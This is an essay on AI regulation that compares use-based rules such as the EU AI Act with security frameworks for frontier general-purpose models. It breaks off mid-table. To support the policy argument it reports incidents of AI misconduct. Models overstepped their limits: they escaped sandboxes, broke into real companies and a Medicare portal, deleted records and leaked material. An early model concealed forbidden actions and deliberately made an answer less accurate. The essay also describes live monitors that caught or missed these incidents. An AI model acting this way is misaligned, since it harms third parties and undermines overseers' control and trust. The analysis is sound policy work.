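# Security Frameworks for General AI: Whether Rules Should Reach Beyond Specific Uses

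## The question, and how rules organised by use work

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are use-based rules, meaning that a company's duties depend on what its system is for. A program that decides who gets a loan carries heavy duties, while one that sorts holiday photos carries almost none. This approach took shape when most AI systems did one job. General-purpose models, which can write, translate, program and do much else, are harder to regulate this way, and researchers and officials now disagree over whether use-based rules are enough. The alternative under discussion is a security framework for general AI, a set of rules and practices for finding, preventing and limiting serious harm from a system, including its theft or misuse, whatever its use.

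In *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, published by the World Economic Forum in October 2025, Walden, Chua and Song make one case for such a framework. They contrast today's AI, "often built for task-specific purposes such as chatbots or image recognition", with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to start actions, pursue goals and keep working without direct supervision. They fear that attackers could use AGI to run whole campaigns instead of single break-ins, and to finish in hours what once took weeks. They argue that defenders would also gain if they adopt the technology faster than attackers do. The paper concludes that AGI will require new approaches to security, and that governments and industry should start securing AI data, models and infrastructure before it arrives.

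Walden and colleagues write about cybersecurity and say little about how the law sorts AI systems. Carried over to regulation, their contrast becomes an argument in four steps:

1. Existing rules for AI work by use. They classify and test a system according to the task it performs.
2. A general system has no single task, so it escapes rules of this kind.
3. Later systems may far exceed human ability, and the harm they could do may be severe and hard to reverse.
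4. Governments and developers must therefore design broader rules now, before such systems exist.

A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. For instance, someone may agree that rules about use fail to cover general systems and still think legislators would write better rules if they waited.

### Specific and general systems today

The argument usually starts from a mistaken picture of current AI. The leading chatbots of 2026 run on general-purpose models, so a chatbot is a poor example of task-specific AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the earlier example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The same underlying model wrote on many topics, handled images, held spoken conversations and debugged code. Developers now also sell agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting through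 software tools, so the claim by Walden and colleagues that current tools respond only when prompted is out of date too.

General systems also have not replaced specific ones. Banks still run scoring models and hospitals still run programs that read scans, often alongside a general chatbot. So regulators already face systems with no single task, which the argument treats as a future difficulty. The European Union (EU) has a separate tier of duties for general-purpose models in its AI Act.

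Use-case-specific AI, also called task-specific or narrow AI, is a system built and tested for one defined task. Wang and colleagues describe how developers gather examples that pair an input with the correct answer, known as the ground truth, and train the system to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also be right about new inputs. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, recall that developers used to build one model per problem, such as deciding whether a bank should approve a loan, what temperature to set the air conditioning to, or whether an image shows a cancerous cell. At that time, they write, "model and use were effectively one and the same."

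A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and go into many products, whatever its maker intended. Developers typically train it by self-supervision, in which the training material supplies its own answers. A language model, for example, learns to fill in missing words. To do this well, it forms an internal representation of text that also works for tasks it was not trained on. A company can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose, even when the company has tuned it to make predictions. A bank can therefore score loans with either a general-purpose system or another kind, and the task alone does not show which it is using.

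AGI is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than being general-purpose. Walden and colleagues themselves call it "more of a moving target than a settled definition", and the proposed measures of generality also differ. Superintelligence, which they treat as a separate and later stage, is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. A model can be general-purpose without being close to either, since it may attempt a thousand tasks and do many of them worse than a person would.

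### From intended purpose to risk class

Use-based rules for AI are a form of risk-based regulation, which Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces to Britain in the 1990s, where officials wanted to concentrate scarce inspectors on the worst dangers and spare everyone else the paperwork. Food safety is one example. EU meat inspectors look for specific bacteria, such as salmonella, and when an examination points to a risk, the animal or carcass gets further checks. The regulator has decided whom it is protecting, what it will measure and what happens after a bad result. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, takes the same approach to software.

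The Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and brings it to market. These duties depend on the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider itself judges whether that purpose is high-risk, and national authorities supervise the judgement.

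This gives providers a reason to describe a product vaguely or to forbid high-risk uses only in small print. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent both. If a provider's marketing promotes a high-risk use, excluding that use in the terms of service would not avoid the high-risk classification. A general-purpose system would also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are a draft and do not bind the courts, but they weaken the claim that general systems escape rules about use, because they treat a provider's failure to specify a purpose as a reason for more regulation.

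Once the purpose is clear, the provider looks up the system's risk level. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The second covers high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the duties. The third covers limited-risk systems, whose makers must disclose some information to users. The fourth covers everything else, which is not regulated under the Act.

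A system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act by two routes. The first, product safety, applies when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second applies to uses listed in the Act's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider whose system is on the list may still argue that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it.

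### A credit-scoring model under the AI Act

A specific case makes testing and legal duties easier to follow. Suppose a software company sells banks a model that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and repayment history.

The credit-scoring model falls under Annex III, which lists systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. Bundling a fraud detector with the model would not change this on the law firm William Fry's reading of the draft guidelines, which is that they cover credit-scoring systems whatever other functions they have. The model does not fall under the ban on social scoring either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, ordinary credit scoring is outside the ban as long as it relies on relevant financial data, leaves out unrelated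 facts about a person's social life and does not lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

Suppose the company has records of 60,000 past loans. It trains the model on 50,000 of them and keeps back 10,000 for testing, which evaluators call a holdout set. Of those 10,000 loans, 500 ended in default. The model flags 800 as likely defaults, and 400 of those borrowers did default. It has caught 400 of the 500 defaults, a recall of 80%. It has also wrongly flagged 400 good borrowers and missed 100 bad ones, which makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 and an accuracy of 95%. A useless model that flagged nobody would also make 500 mistakes and have the same accuracy. The choice of measure therefore matters, and when the task is defined, an evaluator can choose the measure that bears on the harm in question.

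The same results, split by sex or ethnicity, show whether the model wrongly flags good borrowers in one group more often than in another. Lenders might not have such data, and EU privacy law restricts its use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets providers process it when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and requires them to delete it afterwards.

Before selling the model, the company must set up a risk management system. Fry describes this as a continuous process in which the company identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how likely they are under the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and repeats these steps over the product's life. The company must also meet standards for its training and test data and write technical documentation. A conformity assessment then checks the system against the Act's requirements.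 For credit scoring, the company carries out this assessment itself; among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside body. The company then registers the model in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and may begin to sell. A substantial change to the model after that requires a new assessment.

The bank has duties of its own as the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work. It must follow the instructions, put people in charge of overseeing the model, monitor its performance and report serious incidents. Before first using the model, it must also assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights. A bank that takes a general-purpose system outside the high-risk class and uses it to score loans becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, and takes on all the duties the software company had in this example.

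None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in the July 2026 regulation EU legislators moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also kept an exemption for systems already on the market. If the company in the example sells its first copy before December 2027, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

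### What makes such a test possible

The credit test looks routine, but it depends on three features that Wang and colleagues identify in evaluations of task-specific systems.

The company trained the model to predict default, so an evaluator can count how often its predictions are right.

The model accepts only a fixed set of facts about an applicant and returns a score. Nobody can ask it to draft a contract or explain a chemical reaction, so 10,000 past loans can be reasonably representative of the cases it will handle in use.

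A second evaluator using the same records and measures should get the same figures, so a regulator can check the company's claims and a rejected applicant's lawyer can dispute them.

These conditions are met less fully in practice than on paper, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that technical and institutional problems remain. A well-known problem in credit scoring is that a lender learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan. Its records therefore don't show whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and a test on past loans may overstate how accurately a model will judge all applicants. Evaluators can still identify this gap and estimate its size because they know what the model is supposed to do. With a general-purpose model, they have no single purpose to test against. Its developers trained it to predict missing words, and a high score on that task reveals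 little about whether it will treat a loan applicant fairly.

### What the approach gains and what it costs

The best reason for regulating by use is that the same behaviour can be harmless in one setting and serious in another. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a model that occasionally gets a summary wrong. The error hardly matters when someone is summarising a film review for personal interest, but it may matter very much when a lawyer is summarising a contract. An error rate measured on the model alone does not reflect this difference, and a rule that applied only to the model would have to treat both cases alike.

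Regulating by use also lets legislators build on existing laws. Wang and colleagues observe that hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and that authorities had frameworks for employment, credit and housing long before ChatGPT. Responsibility is also easier to assign because the maker of a task-specific system usually knows its final use and often works on it with the customer.

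Rules about use are also harder to evade. Wang and colleagues contrast them with EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to induce mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks, but fell outside the rule. A lender that switches to another kind of model is still scoring credit, so a rule about credit scoring would still apply. The AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, however, and a simple enough scoring formula may not. Even so, Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally target applications and their consequences, and rely on technical properties of the model only in narrow circumstances.

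Fry is less convinced that the underlying method is sound. Placing a use in a risk class requires estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Fry argues that for certain AI technologies nobody can calculate either, and that the choice of which risks to count tends to favour groups whose interests already dominate. The first objection is weak for credit scoring, where decades of records show how often borrowers default, but much stronger for a harm that has never happened. The second applies to credit scoring as much as to anything else, since someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap between them to tolerate.

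The most visible drawback so far has been the cost of compliance, which grows with the number of uses that legislators list. The July 2026 regulation acknowledges that complying with the AI Act has been a heavier burden than expected. EU legislators blame late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and the record supports them on the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, so companies were preparing to prove that they met requirements that nobody had yet spelled out.

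Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act itself requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and only delay the problem. The legislators did narrow the high-risk class a little. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency in a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. But credit scoring, recruitment and the other main uses remain on the list. If she is right, companies will face the same burden again in December 2027, whereas it should ease by then if late standards were the cause.

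Texas went through a similar dispute before its bill became law. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced House Bill 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. It would have applied to any AI system that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material effect on a person's access to employment, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care or the like. It would have required developers, distributors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to write impact assessments and keep them up to date.

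The bill was expensive because that definition was so broad. Far more companies use AI to help with decisions than build it. A large employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could have become the deployer of a high-risk system and had to write an impact assessment, even though it had built nothing and discrimination in hiring was already illegal. In March 2025, Capriglione replaced the bill with a much narrower one, House Bill 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new law still regulates AI by purpose, but it replaces the high-risk class and the impact assessments for business with a short list of prohibited purposes, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite self-harm.

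The US Congress also organised its rules for military AI by use, when general-purpose models were already in wide use. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Department of Defense to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The team must decide how demanding each assessment should be according to "ultimate use case-based risk". It must complete the framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must have assessed all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system is one that has at least 500 users a year in the department and is linked to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious damage. Congress excluded systems that the department uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations, so a model still in the laboratory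 does not have to undergo the mandatory assessment, however capable it is.

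## Where general-purpose systems escape rules about use

Use-based rules work when a provider can state what its system is for, and when any harm comes from that use. General-purpose systems can fail to meet these conditions in four ways. They may have no single purpose to classify. They may gain a dangerous ability as a by-product of general training. They may do harm before any regulated use begins, during training, testing or in-house use. And when they work as agents, they may pursue a harmless goal by means that nobody specified. The evidence for these problems is uneven, and existing law deals with part of them.

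### No single purpose to classify

A company that sells a credit-scoring model can state one purpose for it, but a company that sells a general-purpose model could list hundreds, each with its own risks, so no single risk class fits them all. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can help choose tenants, which risks discrimination, and write children's stories, which risks unsuitable content. It can also draft legal documents, which risks invented facts and leaked client information, and write software, which risks security holes.

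Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a broadly marketed general system would be high-risk by default. That settles whether the duties apply, but the provider must still find a way to test the system. According to Wang and colleagues, evaluators fall back on benchmarks of general capabilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, usually with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. These often bear little resemblance to the work people give the models. For example, a bank could not learn from a good reasoning score how often the model wrongly flags reliable borrowers. Prompting and fine-tuning can also make the same model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task.

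Once the bank adapts the model to score loans, testing becomes possible again because the bank has a defined task and past records, but responsibility becomes hard to assign. The bank did not train the model and may know little about how it works, while the developer may never have expected anyone to score loans with it. Courts generally hold companies liable only for harm they could foresee, which is why, as Wang and colleagues note, telephone makers are not liable for crimes arranged by phone. Product liability law holds the maker of a defective component responsible, but that rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the finished product. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, so a court would have to work out which changes the bank made and whether they caused the harm.

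The EU AI Act avoids some of this by making the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The bank may struggle to meet a provider's duties, but the law identifies who must meet them. The lack of a single purpose is therefore the most manageable of the four failures. When a general model is put to a listed use, a rule can still apply to that use.

### Dangerous abilities as by-products

Rules about use do little when the danger comes from an ability the developer did not set out to build. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026, it described the model's strength in cybersecurity as "a direct result of that broader capability", meaning its skill at understanding and modifying complex software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic had not trained the model on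 security tasks and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

Skill at repairing software overlaps with skill at attacking it, because both require finding the places where the software fails. A developer that wants a better coding assistant may therefore end up with a better hacking tool as well. Anyone who classified the system by its purpose would call it a coding assistant, and coding assistance is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act.

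Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The model solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that an early version was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. However, the simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders, and the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer for testing).

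The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute reported that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

How unusual the jump was depends on which skill is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

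The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations using the model to secure their own software, so they may have searched much harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them remains unclear.

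Even the narrower finding is a problem for rules based on a list of uses. Adding another use to Annex III would not have covered this model, because the use that mattered was ordinary programming. Breaking into computers is already a crime, so the law can still punish an attacker who uses the model, but it does much less to control whether a developer makes the ability widely available. Anthropic decided to restrict access to selected partners, although according to the system card its own safety policy did not require this. Another developer with the same test results could have decided differently.

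### Harm before any regulated use

Use-based duties mostly begin when a provider sells a system or an organisation uses it for a listed purpose. By then, the model may have been through months of training and testing, and the developer's staff may already be relying on it. The US defence act's exemption for models still in research and development rests on the same assumption, that a system starts to matter when it reaches its users.

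Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic was worried about the model's likely abilities, so it first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before an internal deployment. The model passed the review. Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, the model shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it published internal technical material that its user had wanted to keep private. In a test, it was told to escape from a sandbox and notify the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

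Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally. Its automated audits were poor at imitating long working sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. The company also considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour most closely matched what the company intended, but also the one most likely to cause harm through misaligned behaviour. This was because staff gave a more capable model harder work, wider access and less supervision, so its rare mistakes could do more damage.

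Anthropic judged the risk manageable, and the examples it published involve lost work and leaked material, not injury. A legislature could also bring such cases under a use-based rule by adding work inside an AI company to the list of uses the rule covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a developer that deploys its own model to make money on the financial markets. They accept that a use-based rule could address some of the risk, though they generally oppose such rules. Training is harder to cover because a model in training does not yet have a use.

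### Agents that choose their own means

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached public and non-public files in the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was carrying out a health research task at the time. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, describes the government's account of the breach and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's response. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that OpenAI took months to disclose the incident, which Albanese called "way too long". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra too.

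Health research would look harmless in a statement of intended purpose. But an agent has to break its goal into steps, and here at least one step involved accessing files it had no right to see. A regulator who knew only the goal could not have predicted this. The regulator could have banned unauthorised access whatever the goal, as the law generally does, but such a ban is enforced after the access has happened and depends on somebody reporting it.

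In another incident earlier in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, and that the public needed more openness about such events.

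Several developers have also seen models go beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency. OpenAI concluded that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" (quoted on the blog of Paubox, an email security company).

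Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. It found a fourth incident in August. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

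In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

| Model | What happened | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
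| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

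Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But in a longer assessment in September, it concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way. The two problems it named were biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

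The company reached this view partly by replaying the incidents from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped in the actual incident, kept attacking in most of the replays, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

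The test incidents are weaker evidence about everyday use than they may seem. Anthropic had told the models to attack something, had removed the safeguards it puts on released products, and had not said which systems were off limits. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search led to a break-in. But when Anthropic later recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act on the real internet.

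The configuration error does not fully explain the behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The Medicare breach is still the more relevant example for regulation, because it began with a research task rather than an order to attack.

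### Why the user cannot be the safeguard

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying risks of advanced AI are inherently ill-suited to control at the point of use. They mean deception, in which a model misleads its users or developer, and misalignment more generally. A model that acquires such a tendency probably does so in training, before customers use the product. Customers usually have little ability to detect the tendency and even less to correct it. They may also be its victims, and Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it would make little sense to rely on use-based rules against an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own users.

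Ball and Ramakrishnan also object on practical grounds that regulating by use requires legislators to decide in advance which risks come with which uses. More general models may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, and few legislators have the expertise or time to foresee them. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer entity-based rules, which would apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models.

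The paper, published in July 2025, described the evidence for deception as preliminary and acknowledged that researchers disputed what the experiments meant for real use. Anthropic's system card has since added cases from its internal testing. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of Mythos Preview did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. One version obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method, and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. It studied the early cases by reading the model's reasoning and examining its internal activity. An ordinary customer of a closed model could not examine that activity.

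Yet developers can miss these problems too. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 might behave, and when the company went back through the training data, it could not find a single root cause. Controls that operate while a model is working did better. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and that the cybersecurity filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. A monitor that reviewed the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

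Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the user is a poor safeguard, but safeguards need not come before use, because a developer can monitor and block a model's actions while customers are using it. A law could require this, but the duty would fall on the developer whatever the customer's purpose, so it would not be a use-based rule in the usual sense.

### The case for regulating applications anyway

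Wang and colleagues also start from the generality of these models but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect rules for the model itself to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Children's stories, legal drafting and loan decisions have so little in common, they argue, that a rule covering all of them has to leave out the details that make each one risky. Such a rule can address only technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm.

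Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm. They object that the answer also depends on who uses the model, how a company builds it into a product and what checks are in place.

The Mythos Preview case supports this criticism only in part. Anthropic and outside testers could measure the model's skill at exploiting software flaws without knowing which product would use it. Its recklessness was much harder to measure in advance and became clear only in long sessions with real access. Tests of a model in isolation seem to reveal its capabilities better than its future behavior.

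Wang and colleagues want regulators to examine the whole risk chain, the sequence of steps from an intention to a harm, rather than the model. For a biological weapon, someone must have an idea, turn it into biological data such as a genome, make a live organism, grow and test it, and release it. Each step requires knowledge, money, materials or equipment, and every requirement is a barrier. Under their proposal, regulators would first identify these barriers, then work out which ones existing laws depend on, and finally assess whether AI weakens them. A model might merge several early steps into one, suggest materials that nobody controls, or save an attacker time and money.

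This approach can produce sensible rules without referring to a particular model. Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers will probably remain even if AI makes biological knowledge easier to obtain. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers who handle dangerous agents and enforce laboratory security, whichever AI system an attacker has used. Wang and colleagues still would not exempt the few companies that supply general models from responsibility for downstream harm, because these companies control the models' core components and have great influence over everyone who builds on them.

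The method works less well for hacking. An attack on software needs no laboratory or controlled material, so it faces far fewer physical barriers, and much depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems. The example also begins with a person whose intention is irresponsible, misguided or malicious. An agent that breaks into a portal while doing legitimate research does not fit this pattern easily, because the break-in was not part of its assigned task.

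### Whether catastrophic risks qualify for an exception

Wang and colleagues allow rules based on a model's technical properties, but only as a last resort and under three conditions. Rules that don't depend on the technology must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. The benefits of the rule must outweigh the harm it does, for example by burdening harmless systems.

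There is a good case that catastrophic risks meet the condition of impracticality. Wang and colleagues compare them to nuclear accidents, which can do such severe and lasting damage that governments regulate the technology directly instead of waiting to punish whoever caused it. They give the use of AI to make biological weapons and the loss of human control over advanced systems as examples, and accept that such risks call for preventive rules. Hacking meets the condition less clearly. Organisations recover from most break-ins, and the police can sometimes find the culprit, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid might do damage that no later penalty could repair.

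It is harder to show that a risk is severe, plausible and attributable, because Wang and colleagues want evidence but acknowledge that catastrophic harms have little or no historical record. None of Anthropic's four incidents came close to the company's regulatory definition of a catastrophe, which includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. The company judged that Mythos Preview could not significantly help a capable team create new biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. It was less sure about known biological weapons, and with its safeguards in place it rated the risk as very low but not negligible. In one trial, no participant using the model produced a plan for a catastrophe without critical flaws. These findings make the danger plausible but do not demonstrate it. The evidence for a loss of control is even weaker, because the models in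 the 2026 incidents were pursuing tasks people had given them.

Some risks are also easier to trace to a particular model than others. Epoch AI's results link the jump in exploitation to one new frontier model. But Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which found that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. A rule that covered only the most advanced models would therefore do more to address the ability to exploit flaws than the ability to find them.

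Whether the benefits outweigh the burdens depends on what the rule requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A duty to test for dangerous abilities before staff begin using a model, and to report break-ins promptly, would cost these companies little relative to that spending, and Anthropic already does much of the testing. With such a duty, the Australian government would also have learned of the Medicare breach sooner. Requiring a licence for every general-purpose model would be much harder to justify, because it would burden thousands of harmless applications and slow defenders who want to use the same abilities. Wang and colleagues' conditions therefore allow a few duties on frontier developers that do not depend on use, but they do not support replacing use-based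 rules altogether.

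## Whether generality is what makes an AI system dangerous

People who call an AI system "general" often have three separate properties in mind. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, ability is how well it does them, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving each step. A system can have a great deal of one and very little of the others. The Medicare breach and the escaped test runs involved general-purpose models, but that alone does not show that generality was the danger. If it were, legislators could write strict rules for general systems and leave specialised ones to the existing use-based rules.

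### Breadth, ability and autonomy

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the gravest dangers come from AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, the three properties he takes AGI to stand for. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks a superhuman system with all three would be inherently uncontrollable. Systems that lack one of them are easier to govern. A chess program can only play chess, however skilled it is, and a chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to a person. Aguirre would make developers of systems that combine all three strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove fault, and would give developers of more limited systems a way to avoid that liability.

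Aguirre's definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one. He would not count a system as full AGI if it matched humans across most cognitive tasks but still waited for instructions.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had already separated the three properties in *Position: Levels of AGI*. Their grid has two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of ability. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They classed AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as exceptional and narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT was general but only emerging, because a general system's rating is the minimum level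 it achieves on most tasks, and ChatGPT wrote short essays competently but did much else badly. The most able systems on the grid in 2023 were all narrow, though language models have improved greatly since then.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from a task with no AI in it to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but that designers and users still choose how much to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) develops the same idea with an example in which the model, its tools and its surroundings stay fixed and only the user's role changes. A regulator could therefore require a person to approve certain actions without requiring a weaker model. In practice, though, ability and autonomy tend to rise together. Anthropic's staff, for example, gave Mythos Preview harder work and less supervision because it was more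 capable.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that Morris and colleagues treat breadth as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead grade it from 0 to 5, where 1 is a single task, such as one game, and 5 is everything a human mind can do. In the same way, they grade autonomy, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and efficacy, meaning how much the system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter.

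| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
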